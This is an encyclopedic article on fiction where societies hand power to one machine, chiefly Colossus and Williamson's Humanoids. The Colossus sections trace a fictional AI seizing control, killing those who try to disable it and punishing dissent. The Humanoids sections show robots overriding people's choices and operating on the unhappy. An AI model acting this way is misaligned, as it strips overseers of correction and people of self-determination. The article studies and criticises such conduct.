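# Fiction about handing government to a single AI for the sake of safety

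## Stories of rule by one machine, and where they came from

Since the 1940s, many novels, films and television shows have depicted people giving their weapons, economy or whole government to one machine because they trust it to keep them safe. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government puts a computer in charge of its nuclear arsenal. In Jack Williamson's *The Humanoids*, from the late 1940s, robots protect people from harm until people have nothing left to do.

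Four terms help in comparing these stories. In a *handover*, people give a machine control of arms, the economy or government, either by agreeing to it openly or by drifting into it. The *ruling system* is the machine, or single network of machines, that holds authority afterwards. Its *mandate* is the instruction its builders gave it, such as to prevent war or keep people from harm. A handover is *revocable* if people can undo it by a procedure they still control.

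### Handovers, uprisings and tools

Robot uprisings are a different kind of story, because nobody hands power to the machine. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (Marcia Ascher, 1962), a survey for the magazine *Computers and Automation*, describes two early examples. In Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master", a chess automaton strangles its maker after losing a game. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), a scientist builds a conscious metal brain, and while he is away it starts making giants three hundred feet high to conquer the world. The people in these stories have to defend themselves, which is less awkward than dealing with a ruling machine that they or their grandparents may have wanted.

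Some stories about computers and bad government don't involve a handover. Ascher's example is Poul Anderson's "Sam Hall" (1953), where a totalitarian regime stays in power with the help of a computer that keeps its files. The chief programmer starts a revolution by entering false records that blame rebel acts on a man who does not exist. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* entry describes D. G. Compton's *The Steel Crocodile* (1970) and John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) as novels in which a technocratic elite uses computers with good intentions and repressive results. Lilith Lorraine's *The Brain of the Planet* (1929), which HiLobrow has reprinted, comes closer to a handover. Her professor plans a machine whose ideas all humanity will receive and act upon, but he says plainly that the mind behind it will be his own, so he would be ruling through the machine.

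The border can blur, because a government may claim to be obeying a machine that it directs. The same questions therefore apply to every case: who agreed to the handover, whether anyone asked everyone else, what exactly the mandate says, whether people can take the power back, and what they are like after a few generations of being looked after. The wording of the mandate matters a good deal. In John Sladek's "The Happy Breed" (1967), a computer pursues people's health above everything else, and they suffer for it. On taking the power back, Ascher quotes a 1961 editorial in her local newspaper that reassured nervous readers that "one can always pull out the plug", but much of this fiction is about why people can't.

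### Who may rule, and what rule does to people

The question of agreement rests on *legitimacy*, the right to rule as distinct from the power to rule. If the residents of a block of flats elect a treasurer, her right to handle the money comes from their vote, and she keeps it until the next meeting even if she is bad at sums. If a neighbour takes over the boiler without asking anyone and keeps it running all winter, he can point only to the warm radiators. The treasurer's claim rests on consent and participation, while the neighbour's rests on good results. Most ruling systems in fiction are in roughly the neighbour's position. His claim is weaker than it looks, because it lapses when the boiler fails and somebody else has to be able to judge whether the building is warm enough.

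*Paternalism* means overriding people's choices for their own good. A daughter who hides her father's cigarettes is being paternalistic, even if she is right that smoking is damaging his lungs. A machine with a mandate to keep people from harm always has a reason to override their choices in the same way, and one that governed the world could do it to everyone.

*Dependence* is the condition of people who can no longer run their affairs without the machine. A driver who has followed a navigation app for ten years may be unable to cross her own town without it. Whole societies can likewise lose the skills, the institutions or the will to govern themselves. Dependence can make a handover impossible to reverse in practice, since a parliament might still have the legal right to switch the ruling system off when nobody could survive the shutdown.

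*Self-determination* is the ability of a people to decide its own rules and aims, even if it decides badly. A town exercises it by voting to keep a loss-making swimming pool against all its accountants' advice. An official who cancelled the vote would save the town money but take away its ability to decide for itself. Even an arrangement that people consent to can end their self-determination, because they can vote freely for one under which they will never vote again.

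### Lionel Britton's *Brain*

The early stories are mostly about dependence. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) and John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935) are both about people who depend on a machine to provide for them. Franklin (2000) writes in *Computers in Fiction* that by the 1930s, fiction about overdependence on computers, or about intelligent machines replacing people, was quite commonplace. The play *Brain* (1930) is unusual in showing the handover itself, stage by stage. Its author, Lionel Britton, was a self-taught bookseller's assistant and socialist who had gone to prison as a conscientious objector in the First World War.

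Shaw's doctoral thesis, *The Work of Lionel Britton* (2007), gives the plot in detail. In 1950 a manuscript arguing that humanity must co-operate or perish is deposited in the British Museum. A philosopher and the museum's librarian discuss its ideas, but both die in a car accident that evening, and the manuscript lies uncatalogued and forgotten. By 2100, when business and central government still run the earth, it has resurfaced. A member of an Ideas Club takes it up, and his proposal leads to a secret Brain Brotherhood, which sets out to build a giant brain containing all the world's knowledge in the Sahara, where land is cheap. By the twenty-fourth century so many doctors, engineers, writers and workers have joined the Brotherhood that businesses cannot function, and its infiltrators defeat every attempt to hold up supplies bound for the desert. Members of the government apply to join,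 and the Brotherhood approves one of them, largely because he has written a socialist play. The old order falls into chaos and the people take over.

Humanity never votes on the machine or agrees to it as a whole. The play's blurb, which Moynihan quotes in *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?*, describes "the whole of the human race" constructing it, but in the plot a conspiracy begins the work and the rest of the world joins as its alternatives run out. Britton would presumably have answered that millions of people walking out of their jobs is a kind of consent. Those people are certainly participating, but it is less clear what they could do if they changed their minds.

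In the last act, set in the far future, war, money, private property and crime have gone, and disease is so rare that a sneeze causes alarm. Brain, which people now treat as a god, lists the tasks to be done, and people choose among them more or less freely. They must apply for permission to have children, and couples seldom keep custody of their own. A "Death Test" measures whether the old are ready for a painless killing. One character, Wild-Eye, is in no pain and does not want to die, but he wins only a temporary reprieve. Anyone who has a thought against Brain is told that "your psychical basis has slipped", so opposition counts as a kind of illness. Then a star destroys the earth before Brain can find a way to carry life elsewhere.

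Critics disagree about what caused the disaster. For Shaw the tragedy is that people learned to co-operate too late, and Brain's final speech supports him, since it blames the ages in which men preyed on one another like beasts. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Britton, Lionel* entry describes a docile humanity that proves incapable of responding to the danger. Shaw's reading implies that people should have handed over power sooner, while the Encyclopedia's suggests that the handover doomed them. Shaw is probably nearer to what Britton intended, though the speech he relies on is the ruling system's own account of a disaster that happened under its rule. Shaw finds it hard to tell at times whether Britton is serious or satirical, but Moynihan says that Britton openly celebrated the future he described.

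Britton wanted civilisation to have a centre as a body has a brain. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who admired Britton and wrote the introduction to his novel *Hunger and Love*, pointed out in a passage Moynihan quotes that the brain governs the body "autocratically", and that we have no reason to suppose hair and nails like being cut. Russell was joking, but this is a fair objection to every argument that a society would be healthier with a single head. Unlike Wild-Eye, a body's parts have no interests of their own to set against the whole.

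Few people in 1930 considered the politics of *Brain*. When a private producing society staged the play at the Savoy Theatre in London one Sunday that April, much of the audience laughed at it. *Storm of Protest*, a London writer's report printed in the Auckland *Sun* that June, describes Brain's off-stage voice talking for ten minutes without a pause, then drawing yells from the stalls by remarking that it would soon stop because no one would be left to listen.

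### Technocrats, giant computers and the bomb

Three years later a real political movement brought the idea into the American magazines. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Technocracy* entry traces the movement to Howard Scott, who blamed the Great Depression on an irrational price system. He proposed to value goods by the energy needed to make them and replace money with "energy credits". Highly educated people would have to govern, since nobody else could manage such an economy. In January 1932 Scott found a base at Columbia University in a Committee on Technocracy, which broke up the following year. Winter's *The Michelist Revolution* describes the popular side of the movement as a call for messianic engineers to take control.

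Nat Schachner's "The Robot Technocrat" appeared in *Wonder Stories* in March 1933, at the height of the fashion for technocracy. In it, an advanced computer that can predict the future helps to set up a technocracy. This is only a partial handover to a machine, since the computer assists and a technocracy is a government of experts. But the computer's ability to predict the future would make the case for letting a machine rule by results hard to resist, because it could show in advance that a policy will work, while an expert can only promise that it will. Schachner's next three stories, "The Revolt of the Scientists" and its two sequels, went back to human scientists taking power from corporate barons.

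Franklin argues that because the computers of the 1940s and 1950s were gigantic, writers commonly imagined their descendants as colossal, and sometimes gathered the computing of a whole society into "a single centralized mechanical intelligence". This can't be the whole explanation, because Britton had imagined a machine that outgrew the Sahara fifteen years before ENIAC, the American computer that got many science fiction writers interested in the subject. But real computers made a central brain the size of a building look like a realistic prediction. Most writers did not foresee the microprocessor. The great exception was Murray Leinster, whose "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) has a small networked computer in every home. Stories about a single mechanical ruler might have faded sooner if more writers had guessed as he did.

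Atomic weapons gave writers a reason to imagine rule by one machine. Moynihan notes that after the First World War Nobel-winning scientists were already warning that a species that meddled with atoms before overcoming its belligerence could not survive. In 1946, after Hiroshima had made that danger concrete, the Pittsburgh philosopher Oliver Reiser argued that humanity could survive only by giving birth to a "world-brain" and leaving nationalism behind. He insisted that his world state would be democratic, but reviewers suspected another plan for world dictatorship. In 1948 *Amazing Stories* published *The Brain*, written by Heinrich Hauser under the name Alexander Blade, about a mechanical brain that fills a mountain. In its tagline, the magazine ranked the brain above the atom bomb as America's greatest weapon. In the film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), alien peoples have set up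 robots that automatically destroy any species that becomes a threat.

By the early 1950s, the computer and the bomb existed, so a writer who wanted one machine to rule the earth no longer had to invent either the machine or the emergency. But it would be too simple to say that the two together produced the story of the handover. Reiser's world-brain consisted of human beings linked by radio and radar, with no computer in charge, and Hauser's machine was one nation's weapon. The aliens of 1951 had made something much closer to a handover for safety's sake, though to a robot police force and on other planets.

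### How critics have grouped the stories

Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College, looked at the field in 1962 and wrote that the domination of man by machines "no longer seems to be a major theme". Writers seemed to her more concerned with reminding readers that creativity and decisions remain a human responsibility. She explained this partly by her focus on computers, which mostly cannot move. She had left out robots, which Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics had in any case turned into obedient servants.

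Ascher's selection matters more than she acknowledged. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says revolutions against a mechanical mind that rules "more-or-less benignly" have long been commonplace in the genre, and gives as examples Francis G. Rayer's *Tomorrow Sometimes Comes* (1951), Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) and Ira Levin's *This Perfect Day* (1970). The first two were in print when Ascher wrote, but neither is in her bibliography. Her headings also had no obvious place for a machine that people had invited to rule, because she defined domination as machines becoming conscious and turning on their makers.

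Such machines turn up in her survey anyway, under other headings. The best of them is in Michael Shaara's "2066: Election Day" (1956), which she files under elections. A computer called SAM tests anyone who wants to be president, picks the most qualified, and then helps the winner with both routine business and crucial decisions. A few men who know how SAM works have learned to fool it, so they choose the president themselves. The outgoing president tells his successor that SAM could hold the country together, but that there would be no more growth and no new ideas. He doesn't accuse SAM of any bad decisions; his complaint is about self-determination.

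Fifteen years after Ascher, the critic Carolyn Rhodes (1977) wrote about "automated data processing and oppressive government" in *Tyranny By Computer*, a chapter in Thomas Clareson's collection *Many Futures, Many Worlds*. This subject is broader than rule by machine, because an oppressive government can use a computer without obeying it. It would include "Sam Hall" as well as *Colossus*.

Ascher may have undercounted the handovers, but she saw how one could happen without anybody announcing it. She argued that when a computer is said only to gather and analyse information while a human being decides, the human's decision is "merely a last obvious step", because whoever wrote the program and chose which facts were relevant has already shaped it.

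## Colossus: the nuclear arsenal given to a computer

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and Joseph Sargent's film of it, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American President gives a computer control of the nuclear arsenal. Nobody proposes that the computer should rule, but it then takes over the government and everything else, because it can fire a missile at anyone who refuses.

### Why the President gives up the missiles

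In the novel, the President is eager to be rid of the responsibility. He expects the country and the world to be safer with an unemotional, logical computer that no enemy can reach. Charles Forbin, the chief designer, has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but the President dismisses them. *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019) recounts an exchange in which a worried colleague suggests banning scientists from reading *Frankenstein*, and Forbin replies that everyone else should have to read it.

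Dellinger describes Colossus as a computer that reacts automatically to nuclear aggression. This is appealing because a threat to retaliate works only if the enemy believes it. An enemy might gamble that a human president would hesitate to kill millions of people, but not that a machine would. In *WarGames* (1983), a civilian engineer persuades the President's advisers to give a computer control of missile launches for a similar reason, after some missile officers fail to turn their keys in a drill.

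The public learns of the decision afterwards. In its review of the novel, Kirkus Reviews quotes the President telling "the people of the world" that a machine has been responsible for their defence since eight o'clock that morning. His election gives the handover some legitimacy, but he presents it to his voters as already done, and the rest of the "free world" he claims to defend never voted for him.

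In the film, the computer sits deep inside the Rocky Mountains with its own nuclear reactor, behind a moat of radiation. *Colossus*, an essay on the University of Southern California's Scalar platform, describes the opening sequence, in which Forbin walks through the vast installation switching it on. He finishes by flipping a switch marked "Danger Radiation" on a remote control. From then on nobody can get in, and there is no outside power supply to cut. The President calls the installation the perfect defence system.

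*Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, a long analysis on Sci-fi Interfaces, a website about the design of fictional technology, accepts almost everything else in the film but questions why anyone would make the machine impossible to unplug. The objection is fair, but the designers had a reason. A spy who reached an off switch could use it to disarm the country. In the novel, Jack Fisher, a leading mathematician and a duty chief in the office that programs Colossus, works for the Soviet Union. The analysis concedes that it is difficult to decide who may shut the machine down, and when. Forbin's team avoided the problem by letting nobody do it, which protects the country from Fisher but leaves it helpless if Colossus becomes the danger.

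The design has one gap because, according to Sci-fi Interfaces, the film's Colossus can launch the missiles but still needs people to aim them.

### Losing control, step by step

Colossus's first message in the film is the warning "THERE IS ANOTHER SYSTEM". It gives the system's coordinates. The CIA had noticed signs of a large Soviet defence project but didn't know what it was. Soon after the warning, the Soviets announce that their own computer, Guardian, is running. At this point nothing has gone wrong. Colossus has done its job better than its makers expected, and the two governments could still discuss what to do about owning two machines that neither can switch off.

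Colossus then asks for a line to Guardian. Hachette Australia, the novel's publisher, stresses in its description that the computer shouldn't be able to ask for anything. Forbin, who built it, agrees anyway because the request seems to fit its defence mission. In the film, the President hopes to find out what the Soviet machine can do. Either government could still refuse at this point, and neither has received a threat.

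The film opened only a few months after the first connection on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Sargent's two computers begin with multiplication tables and reach calculus in under an hour. Forbin's team studies the printout for a few hours and finds a new statement about gravitation. The machines then switch to a language that no human can read, so the two governments can't monitor the exchange as they had counted on doing.

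They do still control the line, so the President and the Soviet leader agree to cut it, fearing that the computers are trading secrets. Both machines demand that it be restored. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at an oil field in western Siberia and Guardian fires one at an air force base in Texas. Only the computers can stop the missiles, so the leaders give in. Colossus intercepts the Soviet missile, but the American one destroys the oil field and a nearby town. Sci-fi Interfaces points out that the Soviets said they had been trying to reconnect Guardian and couldn't do it in time, so the people in the town died because of a missed deadline. After the launch, the humans can no longer take as long as they like to think, because every minute of delay may kill people.

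Both governments lie about what happened. The Americans announce that a test missile went off course and destroyed itself, and the Soviets blame a meteorite. This presumably prevents a panic, but it also means hardly anyone knows there is something to resist.

Forbin then travels to Europe to meet secretly with Kuprin, the scientist who created Guardian. The two men know more about the machines than anyone else alive, and they can still talk where neither machine can hear. Colossus finds out and orders Forbin home. The computers consider Kuprin redundant, but they need people to do this kind of work for them, so they threaten to destroy Moscow unless Soviet agents kill him at once. The agents choose to shoot him rather than lose the city.

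Next, Colossus has Forbin watched day and night. On its orders, people install cameras and microphones around the programming office and in the missile silos, put a terminal in his living quarters, and build the machine a voice. Forbin wins one concession by persuading Colossus that he needs private time with a mistress, and they negotiate how many nights a week he gets. His colleague Cleo Markham poses as the mistress and carries messages to the rest of the team, whose resistance now depends on what the two can plan in private.

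Forbin reasons that Colossus has no power apart from the missiles, so if they stop working, nobody will have to obey it. The two governments draw up a secret three-year plan to replace the detonation triggers with fakes. Then Colossus announces that it has fused with Guardian, and orders both countries to aim their missiles at the nations it doesn't yet control. Forbin's team celebrates, because Colossus can't aim the missiles itself, and every visit by the crews who do it is a chance to swap a trigger.

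Meanwhile, one of the programmers has suggested a quicker attack that uses their only remaining access to Colossus, which still accepts their input. While the disarming is under way, they try to overload it with a doctored version of an ordinary test program, but fail. Colossus orders those responsible to be executed outside their workplace, insists that the bodies lie there for twenty-four hours, and names their replacements. Nobody dares to disobey while it has the missiles.

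The remaining plan, which relied on fake triggers, was always weaker than it looked. According to Sci-fi Interfaces, the real American arsenal peaked at 31,255 weapons shortly before the film. If saboteurs had disarmed 99 percent of them, Colossus would still have had more than three hundred, and it had never needed more than one or two to get its way. The humans had to disarm practically every weapon before Colossus noticed anything.

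In a worldwide broadcast, Colossus calls itself the voice of World Control and offers people a choice between two kinds of peace, one of plenty and one of the unburied dead. The fan-written *Colossus* page on All The Tropes gives the ultimatum as "Obey me and live, or disobey and die". Colossus then reveals that it has been watching the sabotage from the start, and detonates two missiles in the United States and the Soviet Union, killing thousands, so that people will learn by experience not to interfere. It has also drawn up plans for a larger computer complex on Crete, whose half a million inhabitants will have to leave.

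Colossus never stops depending on people. They aim its missiles, build its cameras and shoot its enemies, and if they all stopped work it would presumably be in trouble eventually. But if they refuse a demand, they might lose a city that afternoon, while complying means giving up only a cable, a scientist or some privacy. Each concession is sensible on its own, but it removes something that would have been useful against the next demand. The humans also can't dismiss the machine's threats as bluffs, because they chose it for this job precisely so that everyone would believe its threats.

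### What the film changed

Sargent and his screenwriter, James Bridges, kept most of Jones's plot but changed the casualties. In the novel, the computers destroy both of the first two missiles once the leaders restore the line, though the explosions still kill thousands. Soviet agents behead the Soviet scientist, who is called Kupri in the book. The novel's conspirators disable warheads during routine maintenance, and when Colossus detects this, it detonates one of the warheads in its silo and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. The book's new computer will stand on the Isle of Wight, whose residents must also leave.

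Jones sets the story in the United States of North America, a name that makes it sound remote. Dellinger places the trilogy in the second half of the twenty-second century, but the first novel implies that the Tunguska explosion of 1908 happened about ninety years earlier, which would put the story in the 1990s. The American publisher presented the threat as immediate with the subtitle "A Novel of Tomorrow That Could Happen Today".

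The most important change from novel to film is in Forbin, who has misgivings from the beginning in Jones's novel. The Scalar essay criticizes the film because any doubts about leaving everything to well-intentioned scientists are "strangely absent", even after the executions begin, and because Forbin and his colleagues are neither punished nor blamed. The novel's Forbin is arguably guiltier, since he saw the danger and built the machine anyway, but Jones makes him suffer for it. After the destruction of Los Angeles, he asks Colossus to kill him.

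### Colossus's argument and Forbin's answer

Colossus defends its rule, partly in the broadcast and partly in conversation with Forbin. It says that it was built to prevent war and has done so, and that people will now enjoy a "human millennium" and rise to new heights, though only under its absolute authority. It denies that they will lose their freedom, which it calls an illusion, and argues that being dominated by Colossus is better for them than being dominated by other humans.

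The comparison with human rulers is the most interesting part of the argument because it doesn't depend on anyone admiring machines. The governments that Colossus replaces have spent years pointing nuclear weapons at each other's cities, and have just lied to their citizens by blaming a meteorite for the destruction of a town. But the comparison leaves out how human rulers lose power. Americans can vote a President out, and even a dictator grows old and can be overthrown by his generals. Colossus will not die, and it has killed people who tried to disable it.

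Sci-fi Interfaces makes a better case for Colossus than Colossus does. It estimates that wars have killed between 150 million and a billion people throughout history, and argues that killing a million people to save another billion would be an excellent trade. People already accept grabbing a toddler who is running towards a busy road, even if the child screams, and Colossus may see humanity the same way.

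There is a lot wrong with this sum. The billion deaths are in the past, and nobody knows how many people would die in future wars without Colossus. The real Cold War is also evidence against the sum, as Sci-fi Interfaces admits. People avoided nuclear war through public education, fear and slow diplomacy, and because Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided in 1983 that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. An automatic system might have had nobody like Petrov in it. The world was lucky to have him, and Colossus could reply that luck runs out. But it can't claim to have saved everyone who would die in a war that may never happen.

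The toddler is a poor comparison too. A parent lets go once the child is on the pavement and expects the child to cross roads alone one day, but Colossus gives no date for giving up control. It also offers people little reason to trust its judgement. Sci-fi Interfaces notes that the film talks about the machine's intelligence more than it shows it, and the best evidence is some new physics, which doesn't show that it can govern. If Colossus could see further than everyone else, it could have explained what it foresaw and why its plan was the best available. Sci-fi Interfaces counts the lack of an explanation as Colossus's great failure. It made demands and killed people when they didn't comply, so they never had the chance to be persuaded.

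Colossus tells Forbin that in time people will regard it with respect and awe, and even love. "Never!" he says. He is withholding his approval, which by now is the one thing Colossus can't take by threatening to launch a missile. He doesn't claim that war will come back or that people will be poorer. The film ends with his refusal, but the novel's last word is "Never?"

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* entry takes the film to mean that it is better to be "human and idiotic", even at the risk of a third world war, than to surrender our autonomy to machines. This is close to Forbin's position. Stated this baldly, it isn't obviously right, because a people killed in a nuclear war has no autonomy either. Autonomy must be worth some risk, but Forbin never says how much.

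### Whether Colossus disobeys

The same entry says that Colossus "develops ambitions of its own" and ignores all commands, and the Scalar essay calls it a megalomaniac. Cynthia C. Scott, in a short piece for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, sees absolute power as part of Colossus's objective, because humans make war and a machine that has to guarantee peace must be able to control them.

Scott's reading explains more of the plot. Colossus does disobey commands, starting when the leaders cut the line, but it also has a mandate and can treat a command as an obstacle to it. According to Sci-fi Interfaces, Colossus improves its own reasoning and hardware, seizes weapons, and tightens its control over people. Writers on AI call this pattern *instrumental convergence*. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more ability, more resources and fewer people able to interfere, so machines with very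 different goals might all pursue those things. A machine whose only goal was peace could therefore behave much like one seeking power.

But it isn't clear that Colossus has described its mandate correctly. The President told the world that its job was to defend the nation and the free world, and Dellinger described the job more narrowly, as only responding to nuclear attack. Neither description justifies firing at Siberia because somebody disconnected a cable, and when Colossus destroys Los Angeles, it attacks the country it was supposed to defend. It has therefore disobeyed the mandate the President described. It has fulfilled the mandate it claims for itself only if a ruler firing nuclear missiles at people who can't fire back doesn't count as war.

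The Americans probably thought that defending the country and preventing war amounted to the same instruction, since both meant deterring the Soviet enemy. The two instructions differ once the computers join forces, because the combined machine has no rival state to deter, only human beings who might start trouble. Forbin's team seems never to have settled which instruction should take priority, and it had already sealed the mountain before the computers joined forces.

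### Worship, overthrow and return

Jones wrote two sequels, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) and *Colossus and the Crab* (1977). In the first sequel, the machine's prediction has come true. According to Dellinger's summary, the book opens five years later, when a body called the Sect worships Colossus and people see "Father Forbin" as its apostle. Colossus has been running ruthless experiments to learn about human emotion. In one, it tests whether an artist will sacrifice his life to try to save the Mona Lisa, and he does.

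The Sect does not prove that people now consent to Colossus's rule, though Colossus could cite it as proof. The worshippers have spent five years under a ruler that vaporised Los Angeles, and it is impossible to know how many would keep worshipping if they could safely stop.

Cleo, now Forbin's wife, and his colleague Ted Blake lead a resistance group without his knowledge. Martians offer the group help by radio, saying they fear Colossus will extend its rule to them. Forbin joins after Colossus imprisons Cleo, and the group follows the Martians' instructions to strip the machine of its memory. The handover can therefore be undone, but only with knowledge that no human had. The conspirators then discover that Colossus had foreseen a threat from Mars and was preparing to meet it. With Colossus disabled, Earth has no defence against the Martians, who are on their way.

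Sci-fi Interfaces, which discusses only the film, raises the question of what would happen if people lived at peace under World Control for thousands of years, forgot how to fight, and then met hostile aliens. Jones had already written a very similar story, but in his it took five years rather than thousands.

In the third novel the Martians turn out to be the living moons Phobos and Deimos, which arrive as two huge black spheres. They want half of Earth's oxygen to protect them against radiation from a nova in the Crab Nebula. Taking it would kill a quarter of the world's population. Forbin holds the world government together by bluffing, while he and Blake work in secret to bring Colossus back. This amounts to a second handover, and the public has even less say in it than in the first, which was announced.

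Blake's group gets Colossus working again, with enough nuclear weapons under its control to destroy the world if the Martians won't back down. Colossus then decides to let the Martians have the oxygen, because it has calculated that the Sun will one day swallow Earth but not Mars, and that humanity will need Mars as a refuge. Without stopping to argue, Forbin takes an old-fashioned warship, destroys the oxygen-collecting machinery, and dies in the attack. Colossus and the Martians only then work out a much slower way to supply Mars without disrupting life on Earth.

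Dellinger reports that Colossus stays on as the guardian of humanity until people have learned enough to guard themselves. This is a milder paternalism than World Control because it is meant to end, though Colossus will presumably judge when people are ready. Together, the novels portray the machine much more favorably than the film does, since in them removing it nearly kills a quarter of mankind. But a man's disobedience led to the better bargain. Colossus, which could foresee events as far off as the death of the Sun, had either missed a way to save all those people or not looked for one.

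### Reception and takings

Reviewers liked the first novel. Kirkus Reviews called its impact "stunning". Alastair Bevan, in the British magazine *SF Impulse*, found it compulsively readable, though he noted that its theme was familiar.

The film was a commercial failure. Universal first released it as *The Forbin Project*, to avoid confusion with Steve Reeves's Hercules films, and opened it without publicity at a single New York cinema in May 1970. It took $7,473 in its first week. The studio withdrew it, then rereleased it in Los Angeles in August as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. In October it played on 37 screens around New York and made a disappointing $150,000. By then, the cinemas that *Variety* tracked had taken a total of $308,828, against a budget of $2 million. Few people can have seen it that year, which limits any effect it could have had on public opinion about computers.

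Critics were kinder. Vincent Canby of the *New York Times* thought it was no *Dr. Strangelove* but full of surprising humour and intelligence. Dave Kehr of the *Chicago Reader* called it above average but said it lacked an effective ending. The film received a Hugo nomination in 1971, and in 1980 the magazine *Cinefantastique* ranked it second among the films of the decade, behind *The Exorcist*. Universal spent years on a remake, with Ron Howard as the likely director and later Will Smith as the star, but never made it. Commentators on AI returned to the original in 2026.

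## The Humanoids: protection that leaves people nothing to do

In Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947), small black robots called humanoids take over one planet after another by offering householders a free trial, whereas Colossus threatens to destroy cities. They come from a distant planet, Wing IV, where a single brain called Central powers and controls them all. "We are all one, really," one of them explains. A humanoid just out of its crate can greet a man by name because another unit met him a few minutes earlier.

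The humanoids' mandate, which they call the Prime Directive, is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". When Astounding Science Fiction printed the story in 1947, it approved of serving and obeying in an introductory line but warned that to protect "was to destroy", so readers knew from the start that the danger was in the protection.

### The free trial

Underhill sells androids, household robots clumsier than the humanoids, in the small town of Two Rivers, and he is behind on his bank payments. He finds a new shop on a vacant lot, with a humanoid as its only salesman. Its brochure shows a young woman toiling at a stove and a typewriter, then lounging while a humanoid does the work, and the shop requires no down payment.

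The next morning a humanoid brings him a form that would assign all his property to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its service. He refuses to sign. "You have no choice, really," it tells him. By evening he has almost no choice, because other people's decisions, each reasonable for the person who made it, have together ruined him. One of his salesmen has taken a humanoid home, learned that he doesn't have to work any more, and resigned by telephone. A customer wants her money back on last week's android. The trucking company that delivers his stock has signed its truck over, and the bank, impressed by the size of the humanoids' deposit, won't lend him any more.

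Underhill goes home to find a humanoid in his kitchen and orders it out. It replies that Mrs. Underhill has accepted the demonstration and that it can leave only if she asks. His wife, Aurora, is delighted with it. It has cleaned the house, done her hair and given their daughter a music lesson. When he tries to persuade her to send it away, she begins to cry, so he gives in. Soon the humanoids add a second storey to the house while he sleeps. The new doors have no knobs, because people no longer need to open doors.

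The humanoids take over public institutions too. One stops Underhill for running a red light and says it is helping the police "temporarily", until every human being is completely supervised and no police are needed. Humanoids also work behind the counters of the bank, which petitions to have him declared bankrupt. The case takes only a few days because every judge and attorney already has a humanoid assistant. A bulldozer driven by a humanoid then pushes in the walls of his agency.

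Underhill never signs the form, and for most of the story nobody forces him to, but his refusal protects him less and less. The town probably loses its last chance to refuse between his two visits to the bank. A human cashier turns him down on the first visit and a humanoid on the second, by which time anyone with a complaint about the humanoids would have to take it to a humanoid. Nobody in Two Rivers has voted on any of this, and no government appears in the story to hand over power.

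Aurora learns later than her husband that the humanoids won't leave. When she asks in tears whether she and her husband can ever get rid of them, the one at his elbow answers that its function is to serve all men forever, and it no longer says it would leave if she asked.

### What counts as harm

A nervous parent might impose many of the humanoids' prohibitions. They take away Aurora's needles and her son's football, skates and pocketknife. They keep her from the stove and the kitchen knives, and forbid people to drive. When Underhill sarcastically asks for a set of wooden blocks, a humanoid explains that wood is hard and has splinters, and offers him plastic ones.

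They also treat everybody as a possible suicide. They won't let Underhill work the taps in his own bathroom in case he tries to drown himself, or open a window in case he jumps. They take Aurora's sweets because the slightest excess weight shortens life, and her novels because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. On other planets they have rationed alcohol and stopped scientific research, since laboratories can produce dangerous things.

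It is hard to say where a reasonable guardian would have stopped. If a broken leg counts as harm, a small chance of one presumably does too, and a machine that acts on small chances has no obvious reason to allow the sweets. The mandate sets no minimum for how likely or serious a harm must be before the machines intervene. It also gives no weight to what their protection takes away, such as Aurora's enjoyment of cooking her family's favourite dishes.

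Underhill's daughter, Gay, gives up the violin, though nobody has forbidden it. She had dreamed of being a great musician, and the humanoids gave her excellent lessons, but she stops because she could never play as well as they do. This is less convincing than the rest of the story. Most children who learn the violin will never be as good as the violinists they hear on recordings, and plenty of them carry on. But the humanoids do all the work, so Gay has no other future to practise for, and she may have understood that.

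The humanoids' inventor built them to ensure both the safety and the happiness of men, although the motto on their name plates doesn't mention happiness. They therefore regard unhappiness as an injury to treat. They use drugs, hypnosis or brain surgery on people who can't be content under the Prime Directive. A man who once tried to kill the inventor comes out of the operating room with a silly grin, whispering that he likes the humanoids because they exist to make men happy.

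Underhill tells a humanoid that smothering people with care "doesn't make them happy", and it invites him to wait and see. His argument is the wrong one because if misery is the only problem with the humanoids' rule, surgery solves it. At the end of the story he is so frightened of the operation that he insists he is perfectly happy, and he rides home with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do. Galaxy Press connects the folded hands with obedience and submission. The humanoids can claim legitimacy only from good results, and the evidence for those results comes from people they have operated on and people afraid they will be next.

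### Why obedience comes second

Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* compares the Prime Directive with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which openly rank protecting people above obeying them. Williamson's motto only lists the two duties. The humanoids' reason for putting protection first comes from the history of Sledge, their inventor, who arrives in Two Rivers as a penniless old man and rents the flat over Underhill's garage.

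Sixty years earlier, on Wing IV, Sledge was a young instructor in atomic theory. He published a few pages of seemingly harmless mathematics, then realised that they described a way to set off heavy atoms at a distance. Scientists abroad had probably seen the same thing. In the war that followed, weak beams could split the silver coins in a man's pocket or the gold in his teeth, and stronger ones blew up the ore under whole continents. The war lasted less than a year and killed almost everything on the planet.

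Sledge then set out to build robots that could clear up the ruins and that nobody could use for war or crime. Politicians and soldiers were already asking him for robots without such restrictions so that they could loot other planets. A robot that will refuse a general's order to kill has to rank something above obedience, and Sledge chose protection from harm. He put no limit on that protection, so the rule that makes the robots refuse to kill also makes them keep Aurora from having a sweet.

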